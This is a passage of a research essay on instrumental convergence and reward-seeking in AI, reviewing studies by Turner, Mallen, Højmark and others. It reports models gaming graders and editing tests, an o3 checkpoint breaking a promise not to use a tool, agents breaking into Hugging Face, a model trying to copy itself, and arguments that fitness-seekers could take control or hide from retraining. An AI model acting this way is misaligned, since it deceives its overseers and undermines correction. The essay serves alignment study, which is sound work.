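Sia also tends to preserve its present desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer acts that leave more choices for later, as in the junction example. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the first tendency, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

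Tarsney is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He treats power as the range of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. If one path offers every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the path with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take that path, and would even accept a small risk to do so.

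Tarsney applies this to survival. A living agent can always do nothing, which he supposes would have about the same results as being dead. It therefore has the one lottery available to a dead agent, and many others. Gallow reaches a different answer mainly because Sia may care about more than results. Being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, and an agent with random desires might prefer either. Tarsney's assumption seems more natural for a machine with a job to do, while Gallow's is closer to knowing nothing about what the machine wants.

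The same reasoning applies to free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. It applies less well to money and computing power, because they don't help with every goal.

Tarsney also proves that some pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

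| What the agent wants | Rule one outcome out | Make one outcome likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which option gives an agent more useful power depends on how easy the agent is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome.

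Most real choices involve trade-offs like this one. Tarsney argues that the exception is a choice that offers something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every agent, that option is at least as good as any alternative. So instrumental convergence predicts a lot about an AI with a good chance of taking control of everything, but much less about one among many rivals, for which a bid for power would be risky and require a lot of resources.

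A person can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they asked for. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power limits another's, but his theorems don't show when that will happen.

### Trained goals are not random draws

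These results all describe agents whose goals nobody chose, whereas developers choose training data and rewards aiming for particular behaviour, and then test the result. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real systems' goals are anything like random.

Thorstad explains why this matters by imagining that he meets an old lady at a crossing. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, and if blackmail and murder are also options, most rearrangements favour a crime. Yet this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than from shuffling numbers. An AI that learns what people care about might likewise be unlikely to end up with the rearranged values.

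He is more optimistic about language models than his evidence justifies. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model understood the instruction better than a simple reward-maximiser would. But the direct question made the monstrous plan easy to recognise, so the answer is limited evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

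Another argument is that training could favour power-seeking without any random draw. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system with a far-reaching goal its developers didn't intend. The system behaves well as long as it expects them to penalise bad behaviour, so it earns high rewards, and these strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. The argument explains how such a goal could survive training, but not how it arose.

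*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), named after Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, looked for the pattern in language models. It introduced a set of test tasks, InstrumentalEval, to compare models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with models trained mainly on people's ratings. In some early runs, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

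Omohundro predicted that AI systems would copy themselves, but it is hard to tell why this model did. The copying may have come from reasoning that copies would earn more, or from imitating the many stories in which AI systems escape. The comparison between the two groups is also hard to interpret, because models from different developers or generations differ in much more than their amount of reinforcement learning.

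### Could power become an end in itself?

Alex Turner has since suggested a different route to power-seeking. People will train AI agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money, access to a system or influence over a decision. Training will therefore repeatedly reinforce power-seeking. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that an agent would come to seek power for its own sake.

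This fits his view that reward strengthens whatever was going on inside the agent when it succeeded. If that was often a drive to gain more access, the drive may persist after it stops being useful, as hoarding did for the Estonian girls in Bertrand Russell's house.

The last step is the weakest. In every case that training rewards, the agent gains power in order to complete someone's task, so training might equally well reinforce gaining access, using it and then handing it back.

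Gwern Branwen doubted that the idea adds anything to ordinary instrumental convergence. An agent that handles unpredictable requests from huge numbers of people should keep some savings or buy a little spare computing power, even if it can't say what they are for, much as people buy insurance. It also wouldn't be strange for some part of the agent to pursue power automatically, as a muscle contracts, because every chain of reasons has to end in something that simply acts.

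In the discussion under *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, another commenter passed on Turner's reply that he meant the agent as a whole, and that it would seek power without any plan requiring it. Gwern answered that he didn't understand the reply. A third commenter offered what may be the most useful reading, which is that the agent leans towards seeking power even when a better strategy is available, because seeking power has so often worked.

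Gwern is right that an agent that gathers power only in case it needs it later would look the same in most situations as one that has come to want power as an end. They should differ when extra power is plainly useless. Suppose an agent knows that its task is finished, that it will never get another and that someone is about to delete its files. The first kind of agent would have no reason to collect administrator passwords, while the second would still take them. The difference would matter to engineers, because they could discourage the first kind from seeking power by making power unnecessary for its work, but that wouldn't discourage the second.

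## Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3 training run

Turner's idea that training could turn power into an end in itself rests on his earlier view of reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward shapes what an agent does without becoming what the agent wants. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

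Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is processing the rubbish, its gripper and the bin, so the reward strengthens habits such as reaching for rubbish that comes into view. Turner sees no reason why the robot would press the button after later learning what it does, because training has never strengthened any thought about pressing it. A robot that wants rubbish in bins would have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would strengthen button-pressing until the robot stopped tidying.

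Turner argues that selecting the agents that get the most reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If a robot scores only by binning rubbish, one that wants a clean floor does as well as one that wants reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores everything, which Turner thinks no real agent would survive.

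He expected trained agents to care about reward, but less than about other things. In a footnote, he guessed that people care about it too, and that most would take the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

This is a good argument against making the wish for reward part of the definition of a trained agent, but it applies less well to language models. The tidying robot had no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed that case. He has since accepted that training could strengthen a model's existing thoughts about reward, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

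### Which motives training keeps

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) extends the selection argument by treating a model as a collection of motives and habits that compete for influence over its behaviour. Training strengthens the ones that lead to highly rewarded actions. The wish for reward is one of these, but there are others.

Suppose developers score a coding model by the share of ten tests its program passes, and two of the tests contain mistakes. A model motivated to write the program the developers intended passes eight tests and scores 0.8, while one motivated by reward also gives the wrong answers that the faulty tests require and scores 1. If each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by its score, the ratio of reward-seeking to the other motive grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 per round. Reward-seeking that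 starts with 1% of the influence would therefore have more than half after 21 rounds. If all ten tests were correct, both motives would score 1 and the ratio would not change.

Real training is much messier, but the example shows how the selection argument fits with Turner's. Reward reinforces a desire for reward more than it reinforces good intentions when the grader makes mistakes that a well-meaning model won't exploit.

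Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could all earn the highest possible score:

| Motive | What the model wants | Why it scores well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something else closely tied to being selected | High scores are what it wants, or how it gets selected |
| Scheming | A distant result, such as a world full of paperclips | It needs to get through training to bring the result about |
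| A mixture of narrower motives | To pass tests in one kind of task, to please a rater in another, and so on | Together, the motives cover everything the grader rewards |

Which of these emerges depends partly on influences other than the score. Pretraining makes a model more likely to behave like the people whose writing it learned from. A single goal of getting reward may be simpler to store than dozens of special rules, and it can guide the model through unfamiliar tasks that none of the rules cover. But special rules are quicker to use, because the model doesn't have to reason about its grader. Training also stops long before a model's behaviour is perfect, so the model may never try a form of cheating that would have raised its score.

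Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their account would help little if accidents early in training heavily shape a model. For example, a model that is caught cheating clumsily might never discover a subtler way to cheat.

Some evidence supports the mixture. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes experiments in which language models learned to exploit four kinds of flaw in their training, such as a score field they could alter. These exploits could carry over to other settings, though only in "structured but limited ways". A single general drive for reward should have made the models more flexible.

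### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as one that aims to help. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

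The obvious way to test for reward-seeking is to describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, but models often recognise the test. GPT-5.5, for example, decided that the contrast between the grader's and the users' preferences was a test, and wrote its code the way the users preferred. Another model looked loyal to the users, but it sided with them because it thought graders would reward that.

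Højmark and colleagues instead trained models to predict the text of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. These described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to one style of code, while another party prefers the opposite style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop, and either will do. The procedure has four steps:

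1. Generate about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions, and about as many in which OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.
4. Subtract the second copy's rate from the first's:

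gap = rate when the grader prefers comprehensions − rate when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. The documents never describe an AI acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate what they have read.

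The experiment includes a second party because an earlier version without one failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European Union law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must want it to obey the law, and started using comprehensions. Someone who looked only at its code would have concluded that it cared about EU law.

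To check the final method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, because the training did shift the model towards users. But the original model's lean makes the size of any single gap between parties hard to interpret, so a change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence.

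### From an early checkpoint to a late one

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training, so the results show what this kind of training can do to a model, not how the released o3 behaved.

For each checkpoint, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as the o3 run went on. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and on a test of promise-keeping, but smaller and less consistent on a set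 of programming exercises and on coding tasks that involved a moral dilemma.

Later checkpoints might just have been better at absorbing the documents. The small change in the other pairings doesn't rule this out, because a model that had always favoured the grader, and had only weak preferences in the other pairings, would show the same pattern as it absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation and several others, and found none that accounted for the results.

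They then repeated the experiment with honesty in place of coding style. In this test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its programming task without the tool. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 attempts.

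| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task didn't make it much more dishonest. The model had probably already learned from training that finishing tasks is rewarded. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 9%. The leadership's demand for honesty had worryingly little effect when the grader seemed to reward something else.

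In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general, regardless of who the documents said wanted it.

The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which a model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning is also consistent with these results. In one attempt, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but concluded that the grader's tests would fail if it gave up. It then promised never to use the tool, but used it. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

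### Models that had learned to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without thinking about reward. But if training in reward hacking also teaches a model to care about its grader in general, the gap should grow.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, had trained two models to write code and rewarded them whenever the code passed its tests. Both learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly these models, and the same models before this training, followed the grader when choosing between comprehensions and loops. They averaged the results over the three parties they had set against the grader.

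| Model | Gap before | Gap after learning to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them can't explain why gpt-oss-120b became so much more likely to change its coding style. It seems to have learned something more general about pleasing graders. But these figures come from one style choice on one set of short tasks. On other tasks and style choices, the cheating models usually followed the grader's preferences more than the original models did, but Kimi K2.5 did not on the promise-keeping test.

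Kimi K2.5's smaller change has at least two possible causes. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Redwood's researchers also had the impression that cheating was less ingrained in Kimi K2.5. If they were right, the same kind of training can leave one model with a fairly general focus on its grader and another with little more than a habit of cheating.

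### Wanting reward or using it

Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is stricter than Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking. A model that breaks its promise both finishes the task and satisfies the grader, so the experiment never makes it choose between the task and the reward. The coding style experiments don't force that choice either, because the program works in both styles.

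The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a case closer to Turner's choice. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4, choosing the reward over the task, as a reward optimizer would. But this is one example, and Turner's definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably.

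Even a model that always followed the grader might not value reward for its own sake. It might follow the grader to avoid being modified, and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish these cases, because in both the model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. The difference would matter once the grader lost its influence, because a model that used reward as a means would then have no reason to keep following the grader.

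A model with a large gap on coding tasks might still try to satisfy people in ordinary conversation, and reason about scores only when a task resembles its training. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run. The extra training on documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

It is also unclear whether o3 had to become more reward-seeking to become more capable. To find out, researchers would need a second run in which the model became equally good at programming without becoming more reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Fable 5 earned less reward in training when researchers pushed its internal activity away from its representation of the grader. So attention to the grader helped the model earn reward. But some of that reward may have come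 from exploiting flaws in the tests, in which case losing it would not make the model worse at programming.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood researcher to OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. Many of the agents had been trying to pass tasks that were accidentally impossible.

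In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks, or to obtain credentials and infrastructure that they could share. In those cases, an interest in scores had led to an interest in resources, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. The transcripts were so long and numerous that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their evidence about motives also comes largely from the written reasoning of the agents under study, and a model can act on motives it never writes down.

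The agents' interest in the scorer fits reward-seeking well, but persistence could explain part of it. OpenAI described the internal model most involved as "highly-persistent", and an agent that keeps trying an impossible task will eventually examine how the test works. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that sought only its own score would have had little reason to do that unless it expected help in return.

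### When seeking reward leads to seeking power

In *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026), Alex Mallen examines what reward-seeking might lead to in more capable systems. He argues that wanting reward is one of several related motives that training could favour, because all of them lead to high scores. A model might instead want each separate action to earn as much reward as possible, or want to be the model that the company keeps and uses.

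A fitness-seeker that wants only a high score on its current task has less reason to seek power than a schemer with plans for the whole world, because it doesn't care what happens after the task ends. It should also be willing to report another copy of itself for misbehaving if reporting earns it reward. Its developers can easily satisfy it by giving it the score. If the highest possible score is 1, a model that is certain to get 1 has nothing more to gain, so its motive isn't acquisitive. A model that cared about all its future scores would have a reason to protect its supply of them, like a robot that earns a point for every cup of coffee forever.

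But even a limited wish for reward can make taking control of the grader worthwhile. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a fail is worth 0, and an agent caught tampering with the grader fails. If the agent has a 95% chance of passing by doing the work, tampering makes sense only if it is more than 95% likely to succeed. If the task is impossible, tampering makes sense even with a 1% chance of success. This may partly explain why agents with impossible tasks went to such lengths in July.

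The length of the task also matters. Mallen points out that an agent scored on writing one small program has little time to gain power over anyone. If the agent is scored on months of work running a company's research, gaining power could become a practical way to raise its score.

In Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen argues that a sufficiently capable fitness-seeker would probably take control from people even if its wants were modest. People are unpredictable and might change the grader or fail to deliver a promised reward, so an agent that could reliably take over would be surer of its score if it did. Similarly, the ideal reward-seeker in the delusion box already has the maximum reward but still has a reason to defend the box. Mallen has some doubts about whether wanting reward on one task would lead directly to taking over the world. The argument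 does seem to need an agent that is almost certain to win, since a failed attempt would lose it a reward it could have had by cooperating.

He also describes less direct routes. Because such agents take little to satisfy, a person or another AI could offer them reward in exchange for help gaining power. A single agent might also form a long-term ambition and pass it to others through shared files or memory. The agents in July cooperated across separate tasks, sometimes to their own detriment. That weakens the hope that each copy's interest in its own score will keep the copies from working together, though Mallen had never thought this hope very secure. He calls his analysis speculative, and nobody has yet seen a fitness-seeker capable enough to test most of it.

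Developers might try to find fitness-seekers with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own reward inside a sealed system and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A model that seeks immediate reward should accept if it treats the offer as real, even though accepting reveals its goal to the developers. But one that seeks to stay in use should refuse, because accepting could lead the company to retrain or replace it.

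If developers repeatedly retrain the models that accept, they may end up with models that can hide. Mallen thinks this is one of the main ways a fairly manageable problem could become dangerous. A model motivated to stay in use has a lasting reason to seek power over the people who could replace it, and its developers can't satisfy that motive just by giving the model the highest score.

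## What rewards do to values a language model already has

Mallen's analysis concerns motives that training might add to a model. Developers also want to know what training does to the values a model already has. Deci's students and Lepper's nursery-school children tended to do less of an activity they liked after experimenters rewarded them for it and then stopped the rewards. If reward did the same to language models, a developer who rewarded honesty could end up with a less honest model.

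### Why rewards don't crowd each other out by themselves

The training program adds rewards together, as it did with the curiosity bonuses in Atari games, so adding or removing one doesn't change the others. If the office robot earns 1 for coffee and a curiosity bonus of 0.1 for each new square, the bonus is still 0.1 after engineers remove the coffee reward.

The robot's policy is less well protected, because both rewards change the same weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does). Imagine a fork with an unexplored corridor on the left and the kitchen on the right, where a single weight w sets the robot's chance of turning left:

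p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

The curiosity bonus has raised w to 2, so the robot explores 88% of the time. Training with the coffee reward then lowers w to −2, and the robot explores only 12% of the time. If the engineers remove the coffee reward and stop training, w stays at −2 and the robot still explores only 12% of the time. This drop in exploring is much like the drop in Deci's laboratory.

But Deci paid people for the activity they already liked, while this robot was rewarded for doing something else. If the engineers had given it extra reward for exploring, training would have raised w further, and the robot would have kept exploring after the extra reward stopped. So when the new reward and the old disposition agree, ordinary reinforcement should produce the opposite of crowding-out. When they conflict, the new behaviour should displace the old one, whether or not the robot wants either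 reward.

Many of a language model's billions of weights affect more than one behaviour, so rewarding one behaviour can unintentionally change others.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, set up a direct conflict between a model's values and its rewards. They first gave gpt-oss-20b a new constitution through character training, which teaches a language model to hold a described set of values and rules. The constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones. The original model had no such cheese preference, so the last rule made it easy to check whether the training had worked. After training, the model almost always chose the cheese the rule favoured.

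They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests, such as requests for help with crimes, when these were rewritten as maths problems. They still penalised it for answering the same requests written in plain language. For comparison, they gave the original gpt-oss-20b the same rewards.

Before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of a separate set of disguised requests. After 60 steps, the rate was 82%, compared with 60% for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the rates were about the same. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was still 65%.

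Even the early delay is only weak evidence that the model's values resisted the reward. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm took about as long to learn to give harmful answers, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

The clearest difference was in the models' written reasoning. The character-trained models gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules did not apply, for example because something was "just a small weapon". The original model gave only 34% of its harmful answers after such an argument, and often treated the request as an ordinary maths problem.

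Khursheed and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but a more ordinary explanation may account for much of it. The constitution required the models to check every request for harm before answering, and the new training rewarded them only when they went on to answer. They could satisfy both by checking a request and then concluding that it was allowed. They still consulted the rules, but doing so no longer protected anyone. Reminding the models of their constitution did not bring their refusals back, though a developer could still watch for such excuses as a warning sign.

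The reasons the constitution gave for its rules made little difference. One version gave none, another said the rules were binding because they were in the constitution, and a third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Models trained on each version ended up about equally harmful and made similar excuses. This is only modest evidence against explaining rules to models, because the researchers ran character training only once for each version, and national advantage is an unusual reason to be honest.

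In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one coding test rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and their rule against cheating lost most of its effect on the tasks where cheating was rewarded. The rule kept some effect on short writing tasks, which were unlike anything in this training. There, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model.

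The preference for America often weakened even when the later training didn't oppose it, while the preference for cheese mostly survived. So a model can lose a value even when the reward doesn't conflict with it. Any test for crowding-out would have to account for this general weakening.

### What a model hears about a rewarded act

Training a model to misbehave in one way can make it misbehave in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

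In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking could have the same effect. They used coding tasks from the company's real training, which models could pass by cheating. According to Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked: preventing cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and a method called inoculation prompting.

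Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrate the method with a harmless example:

1. Take correct answers to maths questions and rewrite them in Spanish and in capital letters.
2. Put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each one.
3. Train a model on these examples.
4. Remove the instruction and ask the model about something else.

The model answers in English, often in capitals. Without the instruction in step 2, it learns both habits.

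The usual training penalty, −ln p for an answer with probability p, helps explain this. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, and training has a lot to correct. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the penalty is only 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so training still has to teach those.

The wording of the instruction matters. When models were trained to write insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code limited the spread of misbehaviour, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors did not. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Nevan Wichers and colleagues, recommends testing prompts before training and picking the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour.

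MacDiarmid's team used the same idea in reinforcement learning. One of their prompts asked the model to cheat because this would help the developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model still learned to cheat, but this led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds, although the rewarded act was the same and only its description had changed.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Learning to cheat made the model more misaligned generally, but an inoculation prompt kept its misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four other open models at the UK AI Security Institute. These models learned to cheat in most runs, but the wider misbehaviour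 was inconsistent and inoculation had no clear benefit.

Inoculation can also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues found that models which behaved well on standard questions could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when the models had learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Anthropic's reinforcement learning probably does both, so its models may be less vulnerable.

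### How far this resembles self-perception

Lepper thought that children who drew for a certificate came to believe they were drawing for the certificate rather than because they enjoyed it. Golechha and colleagues similarly conjecture that training moves models from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

In both cases, an outside reason can take the place of a trait. When a model cheats because the prompt asked it to, training can strengthen its tendency to follow instructions instead of a general tendency to cheat. In the nursery school, the outside reason seemed to make children lose an interest they already had, whereas in the models it kept a bad trait from forming. Crowding-out would require a model to lose a trait it had before training, and none of the inoculation experiments showed this.

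The likeness also weakens when researchers change a model's stated beliefs. Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The models then described reward hacking favorably, even when someone argued against them, and judged their own cheating less harshly. But after learning to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. If emergent misalignment depended on a model's stated opinion of its conduct, the documents should have lowered these scores.

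Other documents did influence what the models learned. When documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character in ordinary text. They tested only one base model, and more documents might have worked better.

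Inoculation seems to depend more on the text in the model's context when it acts than on what the model infers about itself. That would explain why an instruction given at that moment worked when thousands of earlier documents did not, and why a prompt with similar wording but the opposite meaning can bring the misbehaviour back.

### Giving the model a wish that developers can satisfy

Developers could also accept that flawed rewards will teach models to cheat, and try to choose which motive the cheating strengthens. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders proposes teaching a model, before reinforcement learning, to want a high score on its current task and nothing beyond that. The motivation is named after the channel that carries floodwater safely past a dam. If the model later cheats, training should strengthen this desire rather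 than a more dangerous one.

Once the model is in use, its developers promise it the top score whatever it does. Suppose that on an impossible task, without this promise, cheating scores 1 and an honest failure scores 0, and that the model also values honesty at 0.1. Cheating is then worth 1 in total and honesty only 0.1. With the promise, both options score 1, so honesty is worth more, at 1.1 compared with 1 for cheating.

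This is the reverse of an acquisitive drive, and Anders compares it to hunger. It might suit a model like the late o3 checkpoint, whose choices OpenAI found to depend heavily on what it believed about the grader. But the promise works only if the model still has some honesty left after training. If the 0.1 has fallen to zero, the model has no reason to prefer the honest answer. Anders calls this a major uncertainty, and the losses that Khursheed's team measured are a good reason to take it seriously.

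A model that learned its skills while pursuing scores might also stop using them fully when the score is guaranteed. That would resemble crowding-out more than anything in the inoculation experiments does.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes an initial experiment in which researchers trained a Llama model on documents about a fictional AI with such a motivation, then on 200 worked examples in which the AI cheated because it did not yet have its score. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding problems it could pass only by cheating. In the final test, they told the spillway models that their score was already guaranteed.

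| Training method | Cheating in the final test |
| --- | --- |
| Spillway, with worked examples | about 10% |
| Spillway, without worked examples | about 100% |
| Best inoculation prompt that gave general permission to cheat | about 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that described the exact trick | about 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway an advantage, because the models with inoculation prompts had no preparation before reinforcement learning. The worked examples also used the same kind of cheating that the later training rewarded, and developers often couldn't predict what kind that would be.

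The model probably didn't learn the intended motive. Before receiving its promised score, it cheated even on easy problems with correct tests, where honest work would have earned full marks. A model motivated by both honesty and a high score would have done the work. The model may instead have learned to cheat whenever a prompt described it as unsatisfied.

Even a spillway that worked well would have limits. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for giving AI systems what they want when it is easy to provide, but says this can't keep them safe indefinitely.

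### Rewarding the values themselves

OpenAI has tried rewarding good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model did better than an equally trained comparison model on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53.

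The improvement depended on which behaviour the researchers rewarded. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also made a model less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks.

Some of the gain could have come from caution, since the model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and the comparison model refused 13.2%. But the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where both models answered.

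These results count against the fear that rewarding a value must undermine it. The model was more honest on tests that offered it no reward, as we would expect from ordinary reinforcement. The results don't show that crowding-out can't happen in a model, because the researchers didn't compare a model that expected a reward with one that didn't.

The new traits also seemed to limit damage from later training. After the researchers trained the model to give bad medical advice, its score on a health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as the 0.35 drop in a comparison model. But its score on a test of general misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the comparison model. As in Khursheed's experiments, the later training mostly overrode the earlier character where it applied directly, while more of that character survived elsewhere. However, this comparison model had not been through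 reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from rewarding good traits.

### Offering a model money

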